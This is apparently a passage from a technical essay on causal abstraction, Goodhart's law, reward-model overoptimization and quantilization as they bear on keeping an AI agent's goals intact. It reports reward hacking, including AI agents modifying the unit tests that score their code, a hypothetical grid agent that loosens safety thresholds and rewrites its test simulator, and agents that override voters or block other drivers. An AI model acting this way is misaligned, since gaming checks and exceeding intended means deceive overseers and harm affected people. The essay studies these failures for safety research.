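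The bound can also guide a search if the fine model is available but slow to run. Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Using causal abstractions to accelerate decision-making in complex bandit problems*, prove that the truly best action trails the top-ranked one in the coarse model by at most twice the sum of the prediction error and the reward error from Zennaro and his coauthors' bound, each at its largest for any action. Dyer and colleagues' algorithm tries every action in the coarse model, discards those that trail by more than this, and tests the rest in the fine one. They applied it to an epidemic in which a planner chooses one community to lock down, using a coarse simulator with larger communities and longer time steps. With a small enough cutoff, the algorithm did better than searching the fine simulator alone. In the campaign's case, with a cost of 2.5, the two options differ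 by only 0.46 in the coarse model. That is less than the limit of 0.96, so the campaign should consult the fine model before it spends the money. Dyer and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may not know the size of the error, which the algorithm needs to set its cutoff.

An agent that can't consult the fine model may never recover from the error. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) gives an example with four states, two of which look the same to the agent but call for different actions. The agent acts correctly in these two states half the time, and each wrong choice loses it a small chance of reaching a state that keeps giving a reward. Its average loss stays the same from episode to episode, while an agent that can tell the states apart learns to avoid nearly all of the loss. The loss per episode grows with the square of the episode's length, since a longer episode has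 more chances to go wrong and more reward to miss. For long plans, ε therefore has to measure the error over the whole plan, which may be many times the error of a single step.

### Repeated changes of model

Suppose an agent states its goal in a model M₀ and later adopts finer models M₁, M₂ and so on, each with a map back to the one before. Let ε₁ be the total variation error between M₀ and M₁, and ε₂ the error between M₁ and M₂. To compare M₂ with M₀, we coarsen M₂'s predictions twice. After the first coarsening, they are within ε₂ of M₁'s predictions. The second coarsening can't widen this gap, because merging states can cancel differences but not create them. M₁'s predictions, once coarsened, are within ε₁ of M₀'s. The total error is therefore at most ε₁ + ε₂, and each further model adds its own error to this bound.

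This argument needs a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance between two models is never greater than the sum of the distances through a third. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how badly one distribution predicts another, does not satisfy it. Rischel and Weichwald describe a model of two air conditioners that affect the temperature of a room. Removing the influence of one unit gives a divergence of 0.22, and then removing the other gives 0.39, but the divergence between the original and final models is 1.52, more than the sum of the two steps. With both units at their highest setting, the original model predicts a temperature above the minimum in 39% of cases, and the final model in 0.01%. The Jensen–Shannon distances for the two steps are 0.2 and 0.22, and the overall distance is 0.37, less than their sum.

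The argument also requires that coarsening not stretch distances. Beckers and colleagues' measure can fail this condition because it depends on the distance the modeler chooses between states. For example, vote shares of 49.9% and 50.1% are close together, but they map to losing and winning. If a fine model has an error of α and the map stretches distances by up to a factor k, the coarse model may have an error of kα.

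As with exact transformations, each step in a chain of abstractions has to cover the same interventions as the one before. If the errors are averages over interventions, the interventions must also occur in matching proportions. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* that averaged total variation errors add if the interventions used to measure each step occur in the proportions that the chain produces.

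Small errors can add up until the guarantee is useless. If an agent changes its model 25 times with an error of 0.02 each time, the bound on the difference in expected utility reaches 0.5, and the bound on the loss reaches 1, the whole range of the utility function. If each error is half the one before, starting from 0.05, the total never exceeds 0.1. But the errors may not shrink, because a change as large as de Blanc's move from classical to quantum physics can come late.

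An agent that plans in its newest model and uses the chain of maps only to look up values does not inherit the old models' bad predictions, but it can lose its reason to trust the maps. In de Blanc's method, that reason is that the two models make similar predictions. If the first and latest models differ by 0.5, there is little reason to think that the state now called "the right temperature" is the one the designers meant. Errors can also add up if the agent replaces the pullback with a simpler utility function at each change. If each replacement shifts some state's value by up to 0.02, the total shift can be as much as 0.5 after 25 changes.

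An agent that keeps its original model and goal guards against both problems, because it can compare the latest model directly with the first. The error between those two models may be much smaller than the sum of the errors at each step. If three successive models put the proposal's chance of passing at 0.648, 0.6 and 0.64, the step errors are 0.048 and 0.04, which add up to 0.088, but the first and last models differ by only 0.008.

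An agent may also have several detailed models of different parts of the world. In *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2026), one model of a forest covers hunters, deer, squirrels and berry bushes, while another covers wolves, eagles, two species of deer, and squirrels. Both map into parts of one coarse model of the ecosystem. The error of each mapping is the largest distance across all choices of which coarse variables in its part to set and which to observe. Schooltink and Zennaro point out that even if all these errors are zero, more than one coarse model may fit.

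Separate exact models of the parts may not determine how likely the parts are to occur together, which matters for goals that depend on the combination. Suppose one exact model gives the proposal a 0.5 chance of passing and another gives the mayor a 0.5 chance of reelection. For someone who only values getting both, the chance of success could be anything from 0 to 0.5. Someone who values each at 1 and adds them has an expected utility of 1 whatever that chance is. Schooltink and Zennaro conjecture that the coarse model is unique if the detailed models together constrain every causal link and every hidden common cause.

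### Large stakes and rare outcomes

Even when the total variation is small, the error in expected utility can be large if some outcomes matter enormously. Suppose the advertisement has a 1 in 1,000 chance of provoking a riot, which the campaign would value at −10,000, and the coarse model gives a riot no chance. This adds only 0.001 to the total variation, but it lowers the advertisement's true expected utility by about 10, as much as a pass is worth. Rescaling utility to lie between 0 and 1 doesn't help, because a pass and a failure would then differ by only about 0.001, no more than the error. If utility is unbounded, the loss can be arbitrarily large even when ε is tiny.

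Other distances are more sensitive to such a mistake. The Jensen–Shannon distance between no chance of a riot and a chance of 1 in 1,000 is about 0.022, though a modeler might still accept that as small. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite if a model rules out something that can happen. However, Méloux and colleagues show that its errors add along a chain only with a correction term, which stays limited only if the models never disagree about an outcome's probability by more than a fixed factor. The riot example violates this condition because one model gives the riot no chance.

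If the goal is known, the distance between two coarse states in Beckers and colleagues' definition can be set to the difference in their utilities. An error of α then means that expected utilities differ by at most α under every allowed intervention, because the difference between two averages is never more than the average difference. The loss is at most 2α, without any limits on utility. Dyer and colleagues similarly compare reward distributions using a distance that takes into account how far apart the rewards are.

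Rischel and Weichwald object that a modeler who knows the task can judge a coarse model directly by the actions it recommends, and that one who doesn't know the task has no basis for choosing a distance between states. This objection matters little for an agent with a fixed goal, because a distance based on utility is a way of judging the recommended actions. But an error measured with that distance must be remeasured whenever the agent's goal changes, while a total variation error covers every goal with bounded utility.

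### Errors that an average hides

The 2ε bound uses the worst-case error over interventions, but many researchers measure an average. Felekis, Zennaro and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Optimal Transport of Abstractions*, average the error over the allowed interventions, with equal weights unless the modeler chooses others. If an intervention has weight q, its error can be as large as the average divided by q. With 100 equally weighted interventions and an average error of 0.01, the coarse model could be completely wrong about one of them, and maximizing expected utility might select that one. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) also averages over a set of environments, meaning different distributions of the outside factors. Even when this average error is zero, the two models can disagree about interventions or environments with zero weight.

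Averages are popular partly because a modest sample is enough to estimate them. Méloux and colleagues built pairs of fine and coarse models for ten simulated systems, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, and a microprocessor, and then deliberately broke some of them. Their averaged error detected most of the broken pairs almost every time with about 30 sampled interventions.

Rare faults took more interventions to detect. In one test, the fine model was a neural network that ranked the numbers in a list, and the faulty coarse model was wrong only when the smallest number came first. The number of interventions needed grew in proportion to the length of the list. A fault that affects a fraction p of cases takes an estimated 2.5/p interventions to detect reliably, or 2.5 million if it affects one case in a million. In another test, a variable could take the values 0 to 3 but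 reached only 0 or 2 unless someone intervened on it. The faulty coarse model was wrong only about what happens at 1. Watching the system or changing its inputs would not reveal the fault, but an agent able to set the variable directly could run into it.

Success at a task is not good evidence of a small error either. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested three AI systems that learn a compressed model of their environment and use it to choose actions. They call such a model faithful if it meets two conditions. First, as in causal abstraction, compressing the state and then predicting must give the same result as letting the environment change and then compressing. Second, the compression must lose no information about the state.

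One task was to swing up a pole attached to a moving cart. TD-MPC2 could do this from camera images, although its predictions ten steps ahead scored only 29.6% out of a perfect 100%. When it received the exact physical state instead of images, its predictions scored 97.4%. Another system, LeWM, learned without any reward. When it received velocities along with the images, its ten-step predictions scored 99.6%, but it earned a reward of only 178, compared with 757 when it received the exact state. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the task requires planning further ahead than the model could predict accurately.

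Across the three systems, the errors were largest when the cart or pole was moving fast. The researchers call their results controlled counterexamples and don't claim that all such models fail this way. But a low average error over mostly slow states could hide large errors in fast ones, and those errors would matter to anyone who gave the same system a new goal, such as keeping the pole spinning.

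## Optimization that finds unusual fine-grained states

A small average error in a causal abstraction is reassuring only if fine-grained states occur in their usual proportions. An agent that searches among the fine-grained states that realize its goal changes those proportions, and it can do this without gaining new abilities.

Suppose a coarse state has 1,000 realizations, which ordinary processes produce with equal probability. Of these, 999 are worth 1 and one is worth −100. A coarse model that treats every realization as worth 1 overstates the average value by only 0.101. But if the bad realization takes the least effort to bring about, an agent that minimizes effort chooses it every time and gets 101 less than the model predicts.

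Suppose the agent can't compare all 1,000 realizations, so it draws n at random and keeps the cheapest. It will choose the bad one whenever it draws it, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Draws | Probability of the bad realization | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.010 | −0.01 |
| 100 | 0.095 | −8.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | −62.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.99995 | −99.995 |

Ten draws are enough to eliminate the expected value. The agent has the same beliefs in every row and never misjudges a cost. The spread δ among the realizations is 101. A random choice loses a thousandth of that on average, while a thorough search loses all of it.

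Searching harder does damage here because the bad realization is cheap. If cost were unrelated to value, the cheapest draw would be the bad one with probability 1/1,000, however many draws there were. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes a similar point about proxy rewards, the scores that stand in for what a designer wants. A proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant has the wrong values but ranks every option correctly, so selecting by it does no harm. In practice, though, cheaper realizations are often worse. A way of reaching a goal may be cheap because it skips something that people care about but the coarse description leaves out. For example, bribing one voter may cost less than running a campaign.

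### Typical and atypical realizations

Beckers and colleagues give the example of setting a room to an average of 70°F. Someone could reach that average by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but nobody has this in mind when they turn up the heating. A heater with a fan almost always spreads the heat fairly evenly, so an even spread is a typical realization of "70°F" and the superheated corner is an atypical one.

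Which states are typical depends on the process that produces them. A distribution based on how heaters work is little help in predicting the states reached by a control system that tries thousands of settings to find the one that uses the least electricity. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the danger of "optimizing too hard" as leaving the range of typical outputs.

Search can produce either of the two faults seen with total cholesterol, a wrong prediction or a wrong value. If the control system heats only the air around the thermostat, the thermostat reads 70°F while the room is cold, so a coarse model in which the reading indicates a warm room predicts wrongly. With the superheated corner, the average temperature really is 70°F, and a model that contains only the average predicts correctly. The state meets the coarse definition, but nobody would accept it as a room at 70°F.

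The vote has similar cases. If someone forges two ballots, the abstraction map still sends the pattern of marks 110 to "pass", and the model may correctly predict that officials will announce a pass. But most people would deny that the proposal had passed, so we need a different map that doesn't count forged ballots as votes. For the bribed vote, many people would agree that the proposal did pass, so changing the utility function is enough.

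### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down when people start using it to control something. People now usually state his law more simply, saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four forms, only some of which are failures of abstraction.

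Regressional Goodhart arises when a measure equals the goal plus random error. Choosing the highest scores selects for the error as well as for the goal. If a campaign picks the towns with the best poll results, some of them will be towns where the poll happened to be too favorable. When the goal and the error are independent and normally distributed, a gain of 1 in the measure brings an expected gain in the goal of

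Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(error)).

When the variances are equal, half of the measured gain is not a gain in the goal. This happens even when there is only one level of description, so it isn't a failure of abstraction, and an agent that knows the variances can correct for it. Selecting harder still improves the goal, but by less than it improves the measure.

That reassurance depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, making very large errors common enough, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. The 1,000 realizations resemble this case, since one has an error of 101 and the others have none.

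Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection moves the system into states where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention instruments that read too low when the wind exceeds what they were built for, and simple formulas that fit the observed range but fail outside it. This is a failure of abstraction in which a coarse model was checked on typical states, but the search ends in fine-grained states where the model predicts badly or the pullback assigns the wrong value. The superheated corner and the bad realization are both examples.

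Causal Goodhart happens when an agent changes the measure in a way that does not affect the goal, as when a teacher raises students' grades without teaching them anything. If changing grades is an allowed intervention, a coarse model in which grades cause learning is not an abstraction of the classroom, so intervention-based definitions rule it out. But Manheim and Garrabrant point out that causal Goodhart can happen even when the agent doesn't misunderstand the causal structure. A model in which learning causes grades may be a perfect abstraction, and an agent whose utility depends on grades will still change the grades. The problem is then that the agent values the wrong coarse variable.

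Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. According to a story that may not be true, the authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. The other agent can exploit any of the weaknesses above, so whether this is a failure of abstraction depends on which one it exploits. An average error becomes much less informative because the other agent is now choosing the realization.

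### Experiments with proxy rewards

Developers of language models often train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then optimize the language model's answers for high reward-model scores. A score is a coarse description of an answer, since many different answers get the same score. This optimization therefore tests what happens when an agent searches extensively through fine-grained states, which here are individual answers.

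Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran the first careful version of this test. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimized against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by drawing n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score.

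In both cases the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-n selection, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the selected answers and the original ones, and α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β, and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. Gao and his coauthors chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β.

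They attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length long after it stops helping. They did not expect adversarial effects, because their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. That caveat applies less to newer models. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, cite reports of AI agents modifying the unit tests that score their code.

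Later experiments reproduce the pattern with stronger models and different proxies. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to answer medical questions, using as the reward an inexpensive AI judge's score of each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much graded the model's answers to a separate set of 1,000 questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. With science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger judge is also imperfect. But a constant bias would shift its whole curve up or down, and could not make it fall while the other rose.

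The true reward may not rise at all when a proxy is optimized. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, the proxy rewarded surface features of the answers. Training pushed the answers toward those features until they reached the length limit, and the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 over about 15,000 reward calculations. The true reward stayed near zero, averaging 0.03 in the second half of training, while the proxy averaged 1.02.

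*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the true reward inevitably rises and then falls for a broad class of methods that select among a model's answers, including best-of-n. *Optimizing the Score* adds that this holds only under particular conditions. The true reward can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on how the proxy's errors relate to what the search favors.

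More data improves the gold score, but slowly. Gao and his coauthors saw the improvement but could not find a clean formula for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable gold score grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This formula explained 99% of the variation for the smallest proxy, although the plain logarithm did almost as well there. Their theory also puts an upper limit on the gain from optimization. If every comparison is relevant to every prompt, 500 times as much data raises that limit by only 37%.

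### Requiring agreement in the worst case

One reply is to require a coarse model to be right about every realization. The model of the 1,000 realizations would then fail, and nobody would let an agent optimize with it. Alternatively, the agent could value the coarse state at −100, the value of its worst realization. It would then avoid the state and lose the expected value of 0.899 from a realization picked at random.

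The larger drawback is that few useful coarse models would pass. Beckers and colleagues observe that people often use an abstraction so that they can ignore rare cases at the fine level. Describing a room by its temperature would fail if the description had to hold for every arrangement of molecules with the right average energy. Checking is also slow. If one realization in 1,000 is bad, an auditor who draws at random needs about 3,000 draws for a 95% chance of seeing it, whereas the cost-minimizing agent finds it on the first attempt.

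### Choosing conservatively

Another reply is to keep the coarse model and limit the search. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes one such method, the quantilizer, by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. A quantilizer ranks the possible actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of them. A base distribution over actions determines both which actions fall in that fraction and how likely each is to be picked. This distribution might give each action the probability that a human would take it.

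The guarantee holds because a quantilizer takes any given action at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, which *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states formally. If no action is better than the coarse model supposes, the expected loss is therefore at most 1/q times the average loss under the base distribution. In the worked case, the base distribution's average loss is 0.101. An agent that picks at random from the cheapest tenth has 100 realizations to choose from, one of them bad, so its expected loss is 101/100 = 1.01, exactly ten times as much. The designer needs to know only the average loss from the coarse model's errors in ordinary use, not where those errors are.

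Whether 1.01 is acceptable depends on how much the search lowers the cost. Suppose the costs of the realizations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, in the same units as the values.

| How the agent chooses | Average cost | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all | 0.50 | 0.101 | 0.601 |
| At random from the cheapest half | 0.25 | 0.202 | 0.452 |
| At random from the cheapest tenth | 0.05 | 1.01 | 1.06 |
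| The cheapest | about 0 | 101 | 101 |

The best fraction here is about 45%, and the lowest-cost tenth is worse than no search. A given q can be a poor choice even when the loss is capped.

Drawing ten realizations and keeping the one with the lowest cost has the same cap, because it can't select any realization more than ten times as often as a random draw would. Its expected loss is also about 1.01, but its average cost is 0.09 instead of 0.05. This fits Taylor's proof that quantilizers are optimal among strategies whose loss is limited in this way.

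The benefit of drawing more samples grows slowly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that if rewards are normally distributed, the best of n samples beats the average by at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations. This bound is 2.1 for ten samples and 3.7 for 1,000. The chance of drawing the bad realization rises from 0.01 to 0.63 over the same range.

Quantilization gives up the best outcomes, because an agent confined to the better part of what people already do will rarely find a solution that no person would have tried. MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. In the worked case, the chance of hitting the bad realization at least once over 100 separate choices is 0.63 when choosing from the cheapest tenth, compared with 0.095 when choosing at random.

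The guarantee also needs a limit on how much better an action can be than the model predicts. Suppose one realization is 101 better than predicted and another is 101 worse. The average error is zero, so the simple bound implies no loss, but a quantilizer whose top tenth includes the bad one and not the good one loses 1.01 on average. Carey proves that if hidden benefits can be at most c, the guarantee weakens by c(1 − q)/q, which is 9c for the top tenth. If hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

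Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a car had to reach a finish line but earned reward for being far to the right. The reinforcement learning agents gamed the reward in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better. But imitating all the human demonstrations, without any selection, did somewhat better than quantilization in two of the three. In the third, which used a hopping robot, imitating only the top 1% of the demonstrations worked much better than imitating them all.

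As a related safeguard, developers of language models penalize a model for moving far from its original distribution of answers. Gao and colleagues found that such a penalty acted only like stopping early, giving no better gold score for the same distance. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, some combination of proxy and level of optimization will do better than the starting point, even if the proxy contains very little information about the designer's values. The theorem doesn't identify the right level. Aouad and colleagues' results suggest letting the permitted distance grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

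### Adding variables

Someone who knows about the bad realization can add a variable that distinguishes it from the others. The coarse state then splits in two, the spread within each part is zero, and the agent can minimize cost safely. This is the most satisfying repair because it keeps both the search and the value of the good realizations. But if the second-cheapest realization is bad in some other way, the agent will choose that one instead.

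Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and the results of simulated tests. Since most outages are protective shutdowns, the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, and it rewrites the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could patch either fault after finding it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible faults to list in advance.

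One of their theorems gives a lower bound on the information a designer must supply to make a capable agent safe. It assumes that the designer's values are constant within each cell of some partition of the outcomes, just as a pullback is constant on fibers, and that the value of one cell tells us nothing about the value of another. The designer then has to supply at least D/a bits. Here a is the highest chance, across cells, that such an agent could reach a given cell, and D measures how far the required performance exceeds what an agent with an arbitrary goal would achieve. If the required score is 0.5, an agent with an arbitrary goal scores about 0.01, and the chance of reaching any given cell is one in a million, then D is about 2.3 and the designer has to supply at least about 2.3 million bits.

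The bound is large when values are constant only on cells much finer than those in the coarse model. If someone's values really were constant on "pass" and "fail", a capable agent could reach either one, and the bound would shrink to two or three bits. The assumption that cells are unrelated is also too pessimistic about people. Someone who learns that a campaign objects to bribery can guess that it would object to blackmail, so one added variable may cover many bad realizations.

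Developers can also keep correcting the proxy during the search. Gao and his coauthors calculate that collecting fresh human feedback k times during training would add β·d·ln k to the final gold score, if their formula for reinforcement learning holds in every round. Each doubling of k would add the same amount, and the errors they attribute to regressional Goodhart would remain.

Instead of adding variables, Yang and colleagues ignored a random 30% or 50% of the existing criteria at each training step, so that no shortcut would earn a reward every time. On the science questions, this raised the average score from the stronger judge late in training from 50.4% to as much as 57.4%, with no loss in the training reward. It slowed the score's decline but didn't stop it. Even with half of the criteria ignored at each step, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak.

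## New abilities that reach beyond the abstraction

An agent can also reach unexpected fine states by gaining a new ability. Every claim of abstraction holds only for a set of allowed interventions, and this set often reflects what somebody can do at the time. Rubenstein and colleagues give the example of a room with a window and two light bulbs. Someone who can't reach the light switch can still take out the bulbs, so the model allows interventions that turn a bulb off but none that turn one on. If that person later gains access to the switch, the set of interventions grows, and a coarse model that was faithful before may no longer be. Lorenz and Tull's general framework also depends on the set of interventions, because the modeler still chooses which ones to include.

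### Setting the third ballot

Suppose the agent of the campaign that values a pass at 10 and pays 1 for the advertisement can now do more than choose whether to run it. The agent becomes able to set voter 3's ballot, and later the other ballots too.

| Action | True chance of passing | Expected utility from the pullback | Chance in the result model | Chance in the count model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
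| Do nothing | 0.352 | 3.52 | 0.352 | 0.352 |
| Run the advertisement | 0.648 | 5.48 | 0.648 | 0.648 |
| Set ballot 3 to yes | 0.64 | 6.40 | 0.352 | no prediction |
| Set ballot 3 to yes and run the advertisement | 0.84 | 7.40 | 0.648 | no prediction |
| Set ballots 1 and 3 to yes | 1 | 10 | 1 | no prediction |
| Set all three ballots to yes | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

In the result model, setting ballot 3 corresponds to doing nothing, so the model's prediction is now wrong. An agent that plans with this model has no reason to set the ballot to yes, but it may change the ballot by accident. Suppose the campaign pays 1 for a bus that takes voter 3 to the polls, and an absent voter counts as a no. In the result model, canceling the bus saves 1 and changes nothing else, so running the advertisement and canceling the bus has an expected utility of 6.48. But without voter 3, both other voters must vote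 in favor, which has a probability of 0.36, so the actual expected utility is 3.6. Keeping the bus would have given the agent an expected utility of 5.48.

The count model has no counterpart for setting ballot 3, so it makes no prediction. This is safer than a wrong prediction because the agent can notice that the prediction is missing.

An agent that plans with the fine model avoids both problems. It predicts every row correctly and uses the coarse model only to look up values. The pullback always gives a value because it needs only the abstraction map, which covers all eight voting patterns however they come about. The agent will therefore set as many ballots as it can.

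### Whether the pullback is still right

Each voter marked their own ballot when the campaign assigned a utility of 10 to a pass, so its utility function could have been "10 if the proposal passes" or "10 if the proposal passes and every voter marked their own ballot". Both functions gave the same expected utility for every action available then, so the campaign's choices could not have shown which one it held. Once the agent can set ballot 3, doing so has an expected utility of 6.4 under the first function and 0 under the second. The agent should set the ballot if it holds the first function and run the advertisement if it holds the second.

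In *Phenomenological Causality*, Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022) give an example similar to the heated thermostat. Outdoors, "the temperature" can mean that of the air next to a sensor or the average for the region, and the difference hardly matters until someone heats the air around the sensor.

A person who wants the road the proposal would fund may be content with the first function. Most people would choose the second, just as they would deny that a proposal had passed on forged ballots. The party organizer who wants a show of strength has even more reason to object to the first, since a ballot that the agent fills in shows no support. But an author may also welcome new means, just as a patient who wants a low risk of heart disease has no reason to object to a new drug that lowers it. The pullback is more likely to survive new abilities when people care about the outcome itself than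 when they care about how it came about.

Correcting the utility function also requires adding a variable to the fine model that records who marked each ballot. The pattern 111 is the same fine state whether voter 3 or the agent marked the third ballot, so no utility function over the eight patterns can distinguish the two cases.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the same choice in reward hacking, where an agent earns reward in ways its designers did not intend. It separates flawed rewards, which designers have to rewrite, from environments with too few constraints, where designers have to fix bugs or enforce rules they had left implicit. The campaign could likewise add "every voter marked their own ballot" to its utility function, or lock the ballot box. The boundary between the two kinds of problem is fuzzy because the reward and the constraints together specify the task.

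### Finer control

Abilities can also grow gradually, as an agent learns to make finer adjustments. In *Causal Geometry*, Chvykov and Hoel (2020) study which model best suits an agent with limited precision. They score models by effective information, roughly the number of bits an observed effect reveals about the intervention that produced it.

Their first example is a dimmer switch whose position θ runs from 0 to 1 and sets a brightness f(θ), also from 0 to 1. A user who aims for a position misses it by a random error with standard deviation δ, and the brightness has a random error with standard deviation ε. When both errors are small, the effective information in bits is approximately

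−½ ∫ log₂[2πe((ε/f′(θ))² + δ²)] dθ,

where f′(θ) is the rate at which brightness increases with position. This is highest when brightness increases at a constant rate. If both errors are 0.03, such a dial provides about 2.5 bits, equivalent to having between five and six clearly different settings. With errors of 0.001 it provides about 7.4 bits, or about 170 settings.

A switch with only two positions, fully off and fully on, provides at most 1 bit, so the dial is better when the errors are small. But as Chvykov and Hoel increased the errors, the switch did better than the dial. Effective information is an average over all the available settings, and large errors make the effects of the middle settings hard to tell apart. Leaving those settings out raises the average.

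An agent with imprecise control does best to model the light as on or off. As its precision improves, the dial becomes the more informative model, even though the light has not changed.

Suppose the light's owner stated a goal while the agent was still clumsy: "on" is worth 1, and electricity costs 0.2 times the brightness. The agent turned the light to its full brightness of 1, for a total of 0.8. The abstraction map also has to classify the brightnesses in between. Suppose it counts anything from 0.5 upward as "on". This cutoff hardly mattered while the agent used only the two ends of the dial. A precise agent will choose a brightness of about 0.5, for a total of 0.9, and leave the owner with half the light she expected. Effective information can't determine where the cutoff should be, because it measures how much control an agent has and not what the control is for.

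Chvykov and Hoel extend the idea to models with several parameters by defining two distances between parameter settings. One measures how easily an observer can tell their effects apart, and the other measures how reliably an agent can choose between them. A model is informative where the two distances match. If the observer's and the agent's errors shrink together, the information in a model with d parameters grows in proportion to −d log δ, where δ is the size of the errors. Each tenfold reduction in error therefore adds about 3.3 bits to a model with one parameter and 6.6 bits to a model with two. As long as every parameter has measurable effects of its own, the finer model eventually carries more information than the coarser one.

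Which model is best depends on the kind of intervention as well as its precision. In their second example, an experimenter treats a mixture of two bacterial species with two antibiotics and can measure only the total population. If each antibiotic acts mainly on one species, a one-species model is best early in the treatment and a two-species model is best at intermediate times. If both antibiotics strongly affect both species, the two-species model is never best. A doctor who has only unselective drugs can state her goal as shrinking the total population. If she gets selective drugs and one of the species is harmless, that goal doesn't specify which species to kill.

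Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested finer control in a traffic simulator. Their agent set the acceleration of some of the cars. The true reward favored short commutes and smooth driving, but the agent was trained on a proxy reward. The researchers rounded each acceleration to a multiple of a fixed step. As they made the step smaller, giving the agent more precise control, the proxy reward stayed about the same but the true reward fell.

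### Requiring strong abstraction from the start

One way to prepare for new abilities is to accept only strong abstractions. If the agent later becomes able to set more of the fine variables, the coarse model will either predict the effects correctly or make no prediction. An agent that used the count model and stopped whenever an action had no counterpart in it would not change ballot 3.

This protection covers only the variables in the fine model. If the fine model has no variable for the voting rule, and the agent learns to change the rule so that one vote passes the proposal, the count model can pass every test and still lead to the wrong result. Strong abstraction also guarantees nothing about values. Replacing all three ballots corresponds exactly to "set N to 3" in the count model and has the highest expected utility in the table, although it overrides the voters more completely than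 replacing one.

The requirement also excludes many useful models, including the result model and the energy description of a moving object.

### Checking the map again

A less demanding policy is to keep the coarse model but test it whenever the agent's abilities grow. The tester works out the coarse counterpart of each new intervention, alone and in combination with the old ones, and compares the two models' predictions. The tester then describes the newly reachable states to the person who set the goal and asks whether the values assigned to those states are still right. Comparing predictions would have caught the error in the result model, and asking the campaign would have shown whether it cares about the ballots.

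The amount of testing grows quickly as an agent gains control of more variables. An agent can leave a two-valued variable alone, set it to 0 or set it to 1, so each variable it learns to control triples the number of possible interventions. The campaign's agent has 3 at first, 9 once it controls ballot 3, and 81 once it controls all the ballots. With 20 such variables there are about 3.5 billion.

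Someone also has to notice when to test. A new tool is easy to notice, but a gradual gain in precision has no obvious moment to check. Watching the agent's score may not help, since the proxy reward in Pan and colleagues' precision test barely moved. Testers also can't rely on behavior getting worse gradually. In four of the nine combinations of task and proxy that Pan and colleagues tested, the agent's behavior changed abruptly as they enlarged its neural network. For example, an agent rewarded for high average speed learned to block a car on a ramp from merging onto the highway, which kept the highway traffic moving fast but left the blocked car's passengers stuck. These changes came from better search, not new actions, but a tester who expected early warning signs would have missed them.

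A deeper difficulty is deciding which real actions count as which interventions. A defender of the result model could argue that setting ballot 3 changes the type of electorate, an outside factor, so it does not count as "doing nothing" and the model made no wrong prediction. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) prove in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* that this kind of defense can always succeed. If an action counts as an intervention only when its results fit the model's own account of that intervention, every model that matches the passive observations passes every test.

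They consider several ways out, including counting only the simplest action that achieves an intervention. In their example, a person stands at one of six positions, three on the left and three on the right. Two of the left positions yield +1 and one yields −1, while one of the right positions yields +1 and two yield −1. A coarse model that records only the side therefore predicts a two-thirds chance of +1 on the left and a one-third chance on the right. These predictions are correct for someone who chooses a side and lands at random within it. If the simplest action is the least specific one, "go left" means choosing the left side and landing at random within it, so the model is valid.

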